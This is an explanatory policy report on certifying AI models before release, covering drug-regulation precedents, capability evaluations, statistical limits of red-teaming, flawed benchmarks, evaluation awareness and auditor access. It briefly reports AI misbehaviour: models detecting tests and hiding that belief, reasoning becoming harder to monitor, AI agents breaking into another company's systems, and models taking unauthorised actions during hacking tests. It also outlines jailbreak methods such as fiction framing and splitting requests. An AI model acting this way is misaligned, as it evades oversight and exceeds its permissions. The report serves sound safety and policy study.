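Carpenter and Ezell thought the two greatest obstacles were the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators depend on, and the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions. A trial can show how many patients in a thousand suffer liver damage, but nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes that way. Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for AI approval might not exist yet, not that it was impossible.

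The AI Now Institute attributed the FDA's power to its control over which drugs enter the market. A company earns nothing from a drug until the agency approves it, whereas a large technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Once a drug is on sale, the agency's influence drops sharply. Doctors and insurers then provide a second defence because they can refuse to prescribe the drug or pay for it. The institute also found a weakness in the FDA's funding. By one estimate from 2022, company fees paid for 65% of its work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend them.

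The institute did not endorse an FDA for AI. It thought FDA-style checks suited particular applications of AI better than the underlying models. For the models, it suggested looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. Its findings point to a difficulty in designing any regulator, because officials have the most leverage over a developer just before a model's release, when they know least about how people will use it.

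### Certifying something narrower than a model

Supporters can avoid some of these difficulties by certifying particular uses of AI rather than whole models. The FDA already reviews AI systems in medical devices, each for a stated medical use. This is the easiest kind of certification to defend, but it does little about the dangers that prompted the bills in Congress, because a terrorist with access to a general-purpose model does not need a certified product.

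A certificate could instead cover a single capability. President Trump's June order set up a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerously good at hacking. Just Security, a law and policy site, considers the benchmark a sound basis for reviewing frontier models but would prefer the review to be binding. Like a crash test, a capability test measures one hazard against a pass mark. But each new hazard would need its own test, and a model that exceeds the limit may still be safe to offer if its safeguards hold. The regulator would also have to certify those safeguards, perhaps with a rating like the one for safes.

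A regulator could instead certify the company that develops the model. The FAA certifies aircraft factories as well as designs, and an AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's security, testing and response to incidents. Such a certificate would not lapse every time the company updated a model. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so this approach works best alongside capability tests for the few hazards that officials can already name.

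### Crude tests in the early days of drug regulation

AI testing is immature, but this objection is weakened by the fact that the drug regulators' predecessors also started with very little. In 1902 the government chemist Harvey Wiley began studying preservatives such as formaldehyde by giving them to volunteers, who became known as the "poison squad". Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how Wiley came to believe that manufacturers should have to prove their products safe. The law that followed in 1906 required accurate labels and let the government remove products from sale, but it did not require proof of safety or let the government block new drugs.

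In 1937 an American company tested a liquid version of an antibacterial drug for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and then sold it. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. A year later Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad.

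An ordinary toxicity test would have prevented the 1937 deaths, but no law required one. For the same reason, compulsory tests for AI's known hazards could be worth having even if they are crude. Requiring tests may also improve them. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the FDA made companies invest in the research that taught the public how drugs work.

Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and its biggest reforms followed deaths. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is poorly suited to the most severe AI risks, because the first disaster may be irreversible. Until tests of AI models improve, a regulator would also need other precautions, such as an initial release to a small group.

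### What each precedent supports

Car regulation supports the case for recall and sampling in AI. NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, and an AI regulator could similarly open ordinary customer accounts to check that the public is getting the model the company submitted. Salvador regarded substituting a different model as one of the hardest forms of cheating to detect. Anonymous checks would catch a crude substitution but could miss a subtle one.

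The example of electronics supports using accredited laboratories to test AI models, at least for tests precise enough that two laboratories would get the same result. Measuring the strength of a router's radio signal meets that standard, and scoring a model on a fixed set of hacking tasks might, but judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks does not.

The aviation precedent supports specifying the required evidence in writing before tests begin, which the US government has not done in public. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what would make a withheld model safe enough to release. Even a rough certification basis would give developers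 requirements to meet and courts something to review.

Drug regulation is a precedent for putting the burden of proof on the maker. A drug stays off the market until the company produces the required evidence. Applying this rule in full to AI would keep every frontier model off the market, because nobody can prove that one is safe in general. A narrower, workable rule would require the developer to show before release that its model cannot do certain listed things, or that its safeguards reliably stop users from getting it to do them.

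## What can a test before release show, and what can it not?

To apply such a rule, officials would first have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a model cannot do something. They could order capability evaluations, attacks on the model's safeguards, controlled trials with human volunteers, or a written safety argument for outsiders to review. Capability evaluations are cheap enough to repeat for every model. A controlled trial comes closer to measuring real harm, but it can take so long that the models tested are out of date when the results appear.

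### The tests a regulator could order

In a capability evaluation, testers set the model a task and score the result. They often use a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such task, in which the model studied measurements of some RNA molecules, predicted the measurements for others and designed new molecules to score as high as possible. The model made eight attempts, each with two hours of computer time and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, compared the attempts with the work of 57 people it had tested since 2018. On design, the model scored higher on average than at least three-quarters of those people.

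A million tokens cost about $50, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong. Eight attempts therefore cost around $400 plus processor rental, though Dyno must have spent far more on collecting the human scores. The result supports the narrow inference that the model can do this task under these conditions. Anthropic treats it as an early sign of the ability to design new biological sequences, but not as sufficient evidence on its own.

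Experts can also test a model by hand. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in weapons defence and virology tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, the finding could depend on which ones were invited.

To red-team safeguards, testers start with the product that customers will get. They rephrase a forbidden request, disguise it as fiction or split it into innocent-looking parts until something gets past the safeguards. They list the attacks that worked and record how much effort each one took. Most of the cost is skilled labour, and it recurs with each new method of attack. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a weakness, which the developer can try to fix.

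In a written safety argument, the developer breaks its conclusion into claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the danger that a model might secretly work against the company. It makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that any harm from known faults would probably be small. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. Claim 7, that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, raises the Lucretius problem again, because no experiment can establish it.

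An outside review can be fairly quick. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten working days to test how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a member of its staff. METR tentatively concluded that the model could not fully automate such research or drastically speed it up. It said the review was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so a regulator that wanted an opinion on compliance would have to ask for one.

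### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without any AI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

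The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use to carry gene therapies. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

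The main measure was how many people completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which together model the path to making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

Other results slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell task, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished it about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled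 them.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but hardly anyone in either group succeeded. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its headline result is weak evidence that the models were safe. The pooled estimate is more useful because it makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for these novices and these models.

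By December 2026, every model in the trial was more than 15 months old. The trial began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The transcripts show that the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences, a fault that Hong and colleagues say newer biology tools had already reduced. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, as a real attacker would.

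Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 paid hours, not counting staff and equipment. The results appeared six months after the last session. No agency could do this for every release, but it could run one large trial a year on the best available model and use the result to check whether the cheaper tests still predict how much help people get.

### How test results become a release decision

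Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its strongest models as past CB-1, so it screens requests, controls who may bypass the screening and guards the weights against theft. The open question at each new release is whether the model has crossed CB-2.

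That question came up again in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the biology results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Teams worked with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive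 failures of judgment". Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Two months earlier, according to its card, Mythos 5.1 had beaten most of the marks Anthropic set for its automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, for example, where anything above 0.80 counted as notable. Anthropic still judged it to be below CB-2 because the human testers reported that it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misread research papers and produced impractical laboratory plans.

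One exercise gave some evidence against a company's claim that its model cannot replace specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. But these specialists were not the world leaders that the threshold describes, and the teams did not have to carry out their plans.

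The decision therefore rested on judgement, with no pass mark like the crash test's limit on head injury. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He was also "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day somebody works out how to overcome the models' weaknesses. This objection is serious because each card mainly compares a model with the one before, and a steady series of small gains gives little warning of a jump. A user might also compensate for a weakness without a new model, for instance by having a second program check the first one's calculations.

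Anthropic restricted access to some sensitive biology on Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. This was a partial safeguard, meant to reduce the damage if that judgement was mistaken. A regulator could likewise require extra precautions as a model nears a threshold, before there is proof that the model has crossed it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers make n attempts to get a forbidden answer out of a model, and every attempt fails. How often might the model still give that answer in use? If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

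(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in n tests more than 95% of the time.

A rate multiplied by the number of uses gives the number of incidents, as in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). The table assumes 10 million uses a day.

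| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

A thousand trials without a failure cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day after release, though the real number may be far lower, or zero. The count also depends on how the tester defines a failure. A tester who counts every answer that is not a refusal will find more failures than one who counts only harmful answers.

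Small tests are still enough to find common faults. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model insults one customer in fifty, an ordinary benchmark will almost certainly reveal it.

Rare faults are much more expensive to rule out. A computer can send 3 million short questions to a model, but a grader must then check every answer without missing the bad ones. Three million trials as long as an attempt at the RNA task, at $50 each, would cost $150 million. Trials with human volunteers on that scale are not feasible.

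A developer might test each step of an attack separately to save money, but unless the steps are independent, this sets no tighter limit on the model's success rate than the same number of trials of the whole attack. Suppose the model must enter a network and then avoid detection, and it fails all 1,000 trials of each step. This limits its success rate at each step to 0.3%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the whole attack would succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, but that assumes the steps are independent, and a model skilled enough for one may well be skilled enough for the other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that avoids the assumption. It divides 3 by the total number of trials, here 2,000, which gives 0.15%, the same limit as 2,000 failed trials of the whole attack.

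Medicine uses the same 3/n rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Drug researchers have an advantage over AI testers because patients do not try to bring on side effects, whereas some users may try to make an AI system fail.

### Where the calculation breaks down

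The 3/n bound applies only if the test requests resemble the real ones. A tester may write a thousand questions in formal English about well-known poisons, while users write in dozens of languages, attach photographs and carry on a conversation for hours. The bound then covers only the tester's questions. A developer can make the test more realistic by releasing the system early to a small group and sampling their requests, but people's habits change, and a small group may contain no determined criminals.

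Users also search for failures. If a forbidden request succeeds 0.3% of the time, someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Once a reliable attack spreads, the average failure rate is no longer a good guide to how often safeguards will fail. Fable 5, for instance, was suspended after a report of a single way around its safeguards.

Testers can also use repeated attempts to forecast risks. A request that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chance, p, for every request in the test and picks out the ten requests with the highest p. Among these, −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line forecasts how likely the most dangerous request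 in a much larger set is to work.

The method used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and for misuse 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A small test therefore provides far more information with this method than with the 3/n rule. But in the researchers' wider tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They also assumed that attackers would use the same kinds of request as the testers and would not adapt when an attack failed. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their untuned base versions, all from 2024.

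Finally, the product can change after the test. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Virology and toxicology stayed off limits, so the change may well have been sensible, but a certificate based on the original safeguards would no longer have described the product accurately. A regulator could ask for new red-teaming of the safeguards alone, since the underlying model had not changed.

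Developers sometimes test a different version of a model from the one they release. Most human testers of Mythos 5.1 used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version's scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the final model's. The company said this modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment.

### Why failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding it

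If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, testers know it can break into such a network. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also have held back because it recognised the test.

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability more conclusively than it can show that the model lacks one. Suppose officials think there is a one in five chance that Heron, a hypothetical model, can design a working pathogen, and that their test would detect this ability six times out of ten. If the test never gives a false alarm, a positive result proves that Heron has the ability. A negative result lowers the chance only to one in 11. More testing would lower it further, but repeating the same test with the same tools adds little, because it is likely to miss the same things.

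Anthropic's RNA task shows how much test conditions can matter. In a second version, the company gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports by an earlier model, twice as many tokens and 24 hours of computer time instead of two. Its results improved on every measure, so anyone who had seen only the first version would have underestimated the model. According to the LessWrong assessment, even the original comparison with humans was probably unfair, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources.

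A positive result can also mislead if the test only resembles the dangerous task. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology quiz where experts averaged 0.22, but Hong and colleagues found that models with strong quiz scores had given novices only modest help in the lab. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades commercial screening, because a design can pass without yielding a working virus. A positive result is decisive only when testers have seen the dangerous act itself or something very close to it.

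Better tools can make a model more capable after it has passed a test, so a regulator could ask for more than a single score. The LessWrong assessment recommends publishing how the model's results change as testers give it more computing time. If the score is still rising when the computing time runs out, officials should treat it as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

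## Why was the science of AI auditing judged immature, and how far has it come?

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI testing was in its infancy. He could have meant any of several faults, and progress on them has been uneven. Some tests measure the wrong thing, and others give different results when repeated. Tests become too easy as models improve, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Auditors also cannot use even a perfect test without access to the model.

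### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and a regulator would probably start from the same tests. Their usefulness depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. For example, a harmlessness benchmark that only counted refusals would give full marks to a model that refused every request.

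In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, 29 specialists read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About a fifth of the papers did not define the property under test, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or error estimates to compare results, so readers of the others could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

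One of the review's examples is a mathematics competition for American school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark built from the competition and still go wrong with larger numbers.

The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities. But those tests can have the same weakness, as shown by the gap between models' virology quiz scores and Hong and colleagues' laboratory results.

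The best-documented failure is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports. The model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It became a standard measure of programming ability.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that never appeared in the bug report, so a correct fix that used a different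 name failed.

That comes to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Memorisation also made scores too high. The problems and their solutions were public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of them, which means the models had seen them in training. Because strict tests lowered scores while memorisation raised them, nobody could work out a model's real ability from its total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

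OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Leading models' scores on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, some of that 80.3% came from passing broken ones.

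Programming ability is comparatively easy to test, because testers can run a model's code to check whether it works. Even so, the industry relied on a faulty programming test for 18 months. Testing whether a model would deceive its operators is harder, because there is no similar way to check the answer.

### Right once, wrong the next time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, contains 544 questions in groups of four closely related versions. For example, one question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which required a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 answers in all.

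The drop occurs because the stricter score requires a model to answer the same question correctly several times. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four drawn at random would all be right. If a model gets five of the six right, its ordinary score on that question is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one, so its consistency score is 33%.

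The drop would have been larger if the errors had fallen at random. A model that was right 97% of the time, independently on each try, would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Clustering helps an inspector looking for weak spots, but an average score hides them. The least consistent model could solve almost every group of questions at least once, but answered only 18.6% of the groups without a mistake.

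The exam exaggerates the problem somewhat, since its designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Still, a regulator that asked each question once would have recorded a score of about 97% and missed the problem. A certificate should state how many times the testers ran each task, and whether the pass mark applied to the average or to every run.

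### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Mythos 5.1, describes a model's ability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

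Growth at that rate quickly makes a test obsolete. If a new set includes tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage, it will last for three doublings, or about 11 months. METR's previous set was nearly exhausted by early 2026. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

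Longer tasks also take a lot of work to calibrate, because people have to do them first. If three people each attempted 30 tasks of 27 hours, they would spend 2,430 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Human times are therefore often estimated instead of measured. As of January 2026, METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

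In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, has since rerun the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 24 hours might really be 10 or 55 hours.

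The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons are good evidence that models are improving fast, but they would make a poor legal threshold.

The benchmarks may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based estimates of models' time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's method, which converts scores on other benchmarks into METR's units, may explain some of that gap. A regulator that relied on the benchmarks would at least err towards caution.

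METR's November tests included some tasks that a computer cannot mark. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need expert judges, which makes them slow and expensive to run. A regulator would still need them, because Anthropic's framework and the SAFE AI Act both single out automated AI research as a danger, and that research depends on choosing what to study as well as on writing code.

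### Models that can tell a test from real use

Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time and the weakest 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result.

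Even so, the finding weakens a certificate, because a certificate relies on a product behaving the same way in use as it did in tests. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed cars to behave differently in emissions tests, but a language model could behave differently under test even if nobody had planned it.

A test that reveals a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but a finding that the model behaved honestly is weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently in real use. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, calls this difference between test results and real-world behaviour an "evaluation gap". *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that the report offers no method for deciding which safety claims remain valid given this gap.

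More realistic tests will help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an account of work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that people probably do not yet give to AI. A model given such a job could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

To measure whether a model can tell when it is being tested, the institute collects records of its staff using an AI coding tool for ordinary work and checks how well the model can distinguish them from test records. It also counts how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. A regulator could publish these figures with every finding about a model's behaviour, much as a pollster publishes a margin of error.

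### What an auditor can see

An auditor with only a customer's account can measure what the product does, look for holes in its safeguards and repeat a question many times. But she cannot switch the safeguards off to see what the model could do without them, or find out why it gave a particular answer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives auditors more to examine, but this record is becoming less complete. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

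The alternative is to look inside the model. As it works, a model represents information as long lists of numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers try to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from two copies of a model. The first copy turns a list of numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers match the originals, so the description has to contain the information needed to recover them.

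Anthropic used the translator to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. An auditor reading only the outputs would have missed them. The translator's training rewards descriptions for helping to recover the numbers, not directly for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods.

A search for misalignment that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds something. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that such research can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). His team had already turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

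Anthropic's team made a similar shift over the following year. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable, and that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors the company already runs. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A regulator that certified models mainly by scanning their internals would be relying on these tools more than their developers do.

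Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in what AI can do must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. A regulator could apply that principle without waiting for better tools, by requiring developers to report whether each new model is harder to monitor than the last.

Other limits on access have nothing to do with science. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved.

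METR saw much more at Anthropic that October, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, but the public still has METR's conclusions without most of the grounds for them. Better testing methods would not change that, though a law could at least let a regulator read the full version.

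### What has improved since 2023

Britain and the United States have both set up government testing institutes since Amodei testified. The British institute also publishes Inspect, free software for writing and running tests of AI models. A test written for Inspect can run on many models, so one laboratory can repeat another's work. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to let anyone check whether an Inspect test is easy to recognise.

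The evidence on biology has improved too. Outsiders could not check the study Amodei cited in 2023, but Hong and colleagues published enough about their randomised trial for anyone to see that it was too small to settle the question.

Outside reviews now reach the public too, though only in part. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers can discount the conclusions accordingly.

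Testers have also become better at catching their own mistakes, partly with help from AI. OpenAI had AI agents review suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, run the code and study how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and this review found 200 broken tasks out of 731. A separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI says such flaws were costly or impractical to find at scale until recently. The agents missed some of the flaws the engineers caught, notably tests that were too easy to pass, so they cannot yet replace people.

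Running dangerous tests safely is a separate skill. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems during hacking tests at an outside evaluator and at AISI.

### Wait for the science, or require tests now?

If Congress had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024 and required a licence for any model that scored above 80%, by February 2026 the law would have depended on a test that its publisher had abandoned. If Congress had then switched to SWE-Bench Pro on OpenAI's advice, it would have adopted a test with about 30% of its tasks broken.

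People who would rather wait worry about this kind of mistake because a bad test does more damage in a statute than in a company's blog post. Developers would train their models to pass it, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test struck. Officials would have to defend it in court, and customers would take a pass as a promise of safety. Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 for similar reasons.

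They can also point out that nearly all the progress since 2023 happened without a legal requirement. OpenAI audited its own benchmark and published embarrassing results. Google's researchers wrote a test that their own models did not fully pass. On this view, governments should pay for more of this work and write the rules once it is done.

A legislature that insists on a mature science of AI auditing before it acts may wait forever, because researchers would have to catch up with systems that are improving at an accelerating rate. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

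Companies can also limit voluntary work as they choose. Researchers need unreleased models, full transcripts and records of what went wrong after release to find out whether a test is valid, and the developers hold nearly all of these. The evidence that Anthropic redacted in October already exists, so waiting will not make it available. Medicine is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since drug companies paid for better trials after the FDA began to require them.

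The International AI Safety Report calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The report does not recommend either course.

Much of the dispute concerns what the law would require. A duty to run tests, show outsiders the full results and report the uncertainty does not require a mature science. Even a poor test would produce data that researchers could use to find its faults. A duty to pass the tests requires more reliable measurement, because an error can keep a safe model off the market or certify a dangerous one. Congress could impose the first duty now and add pass marks one hazard at a time.

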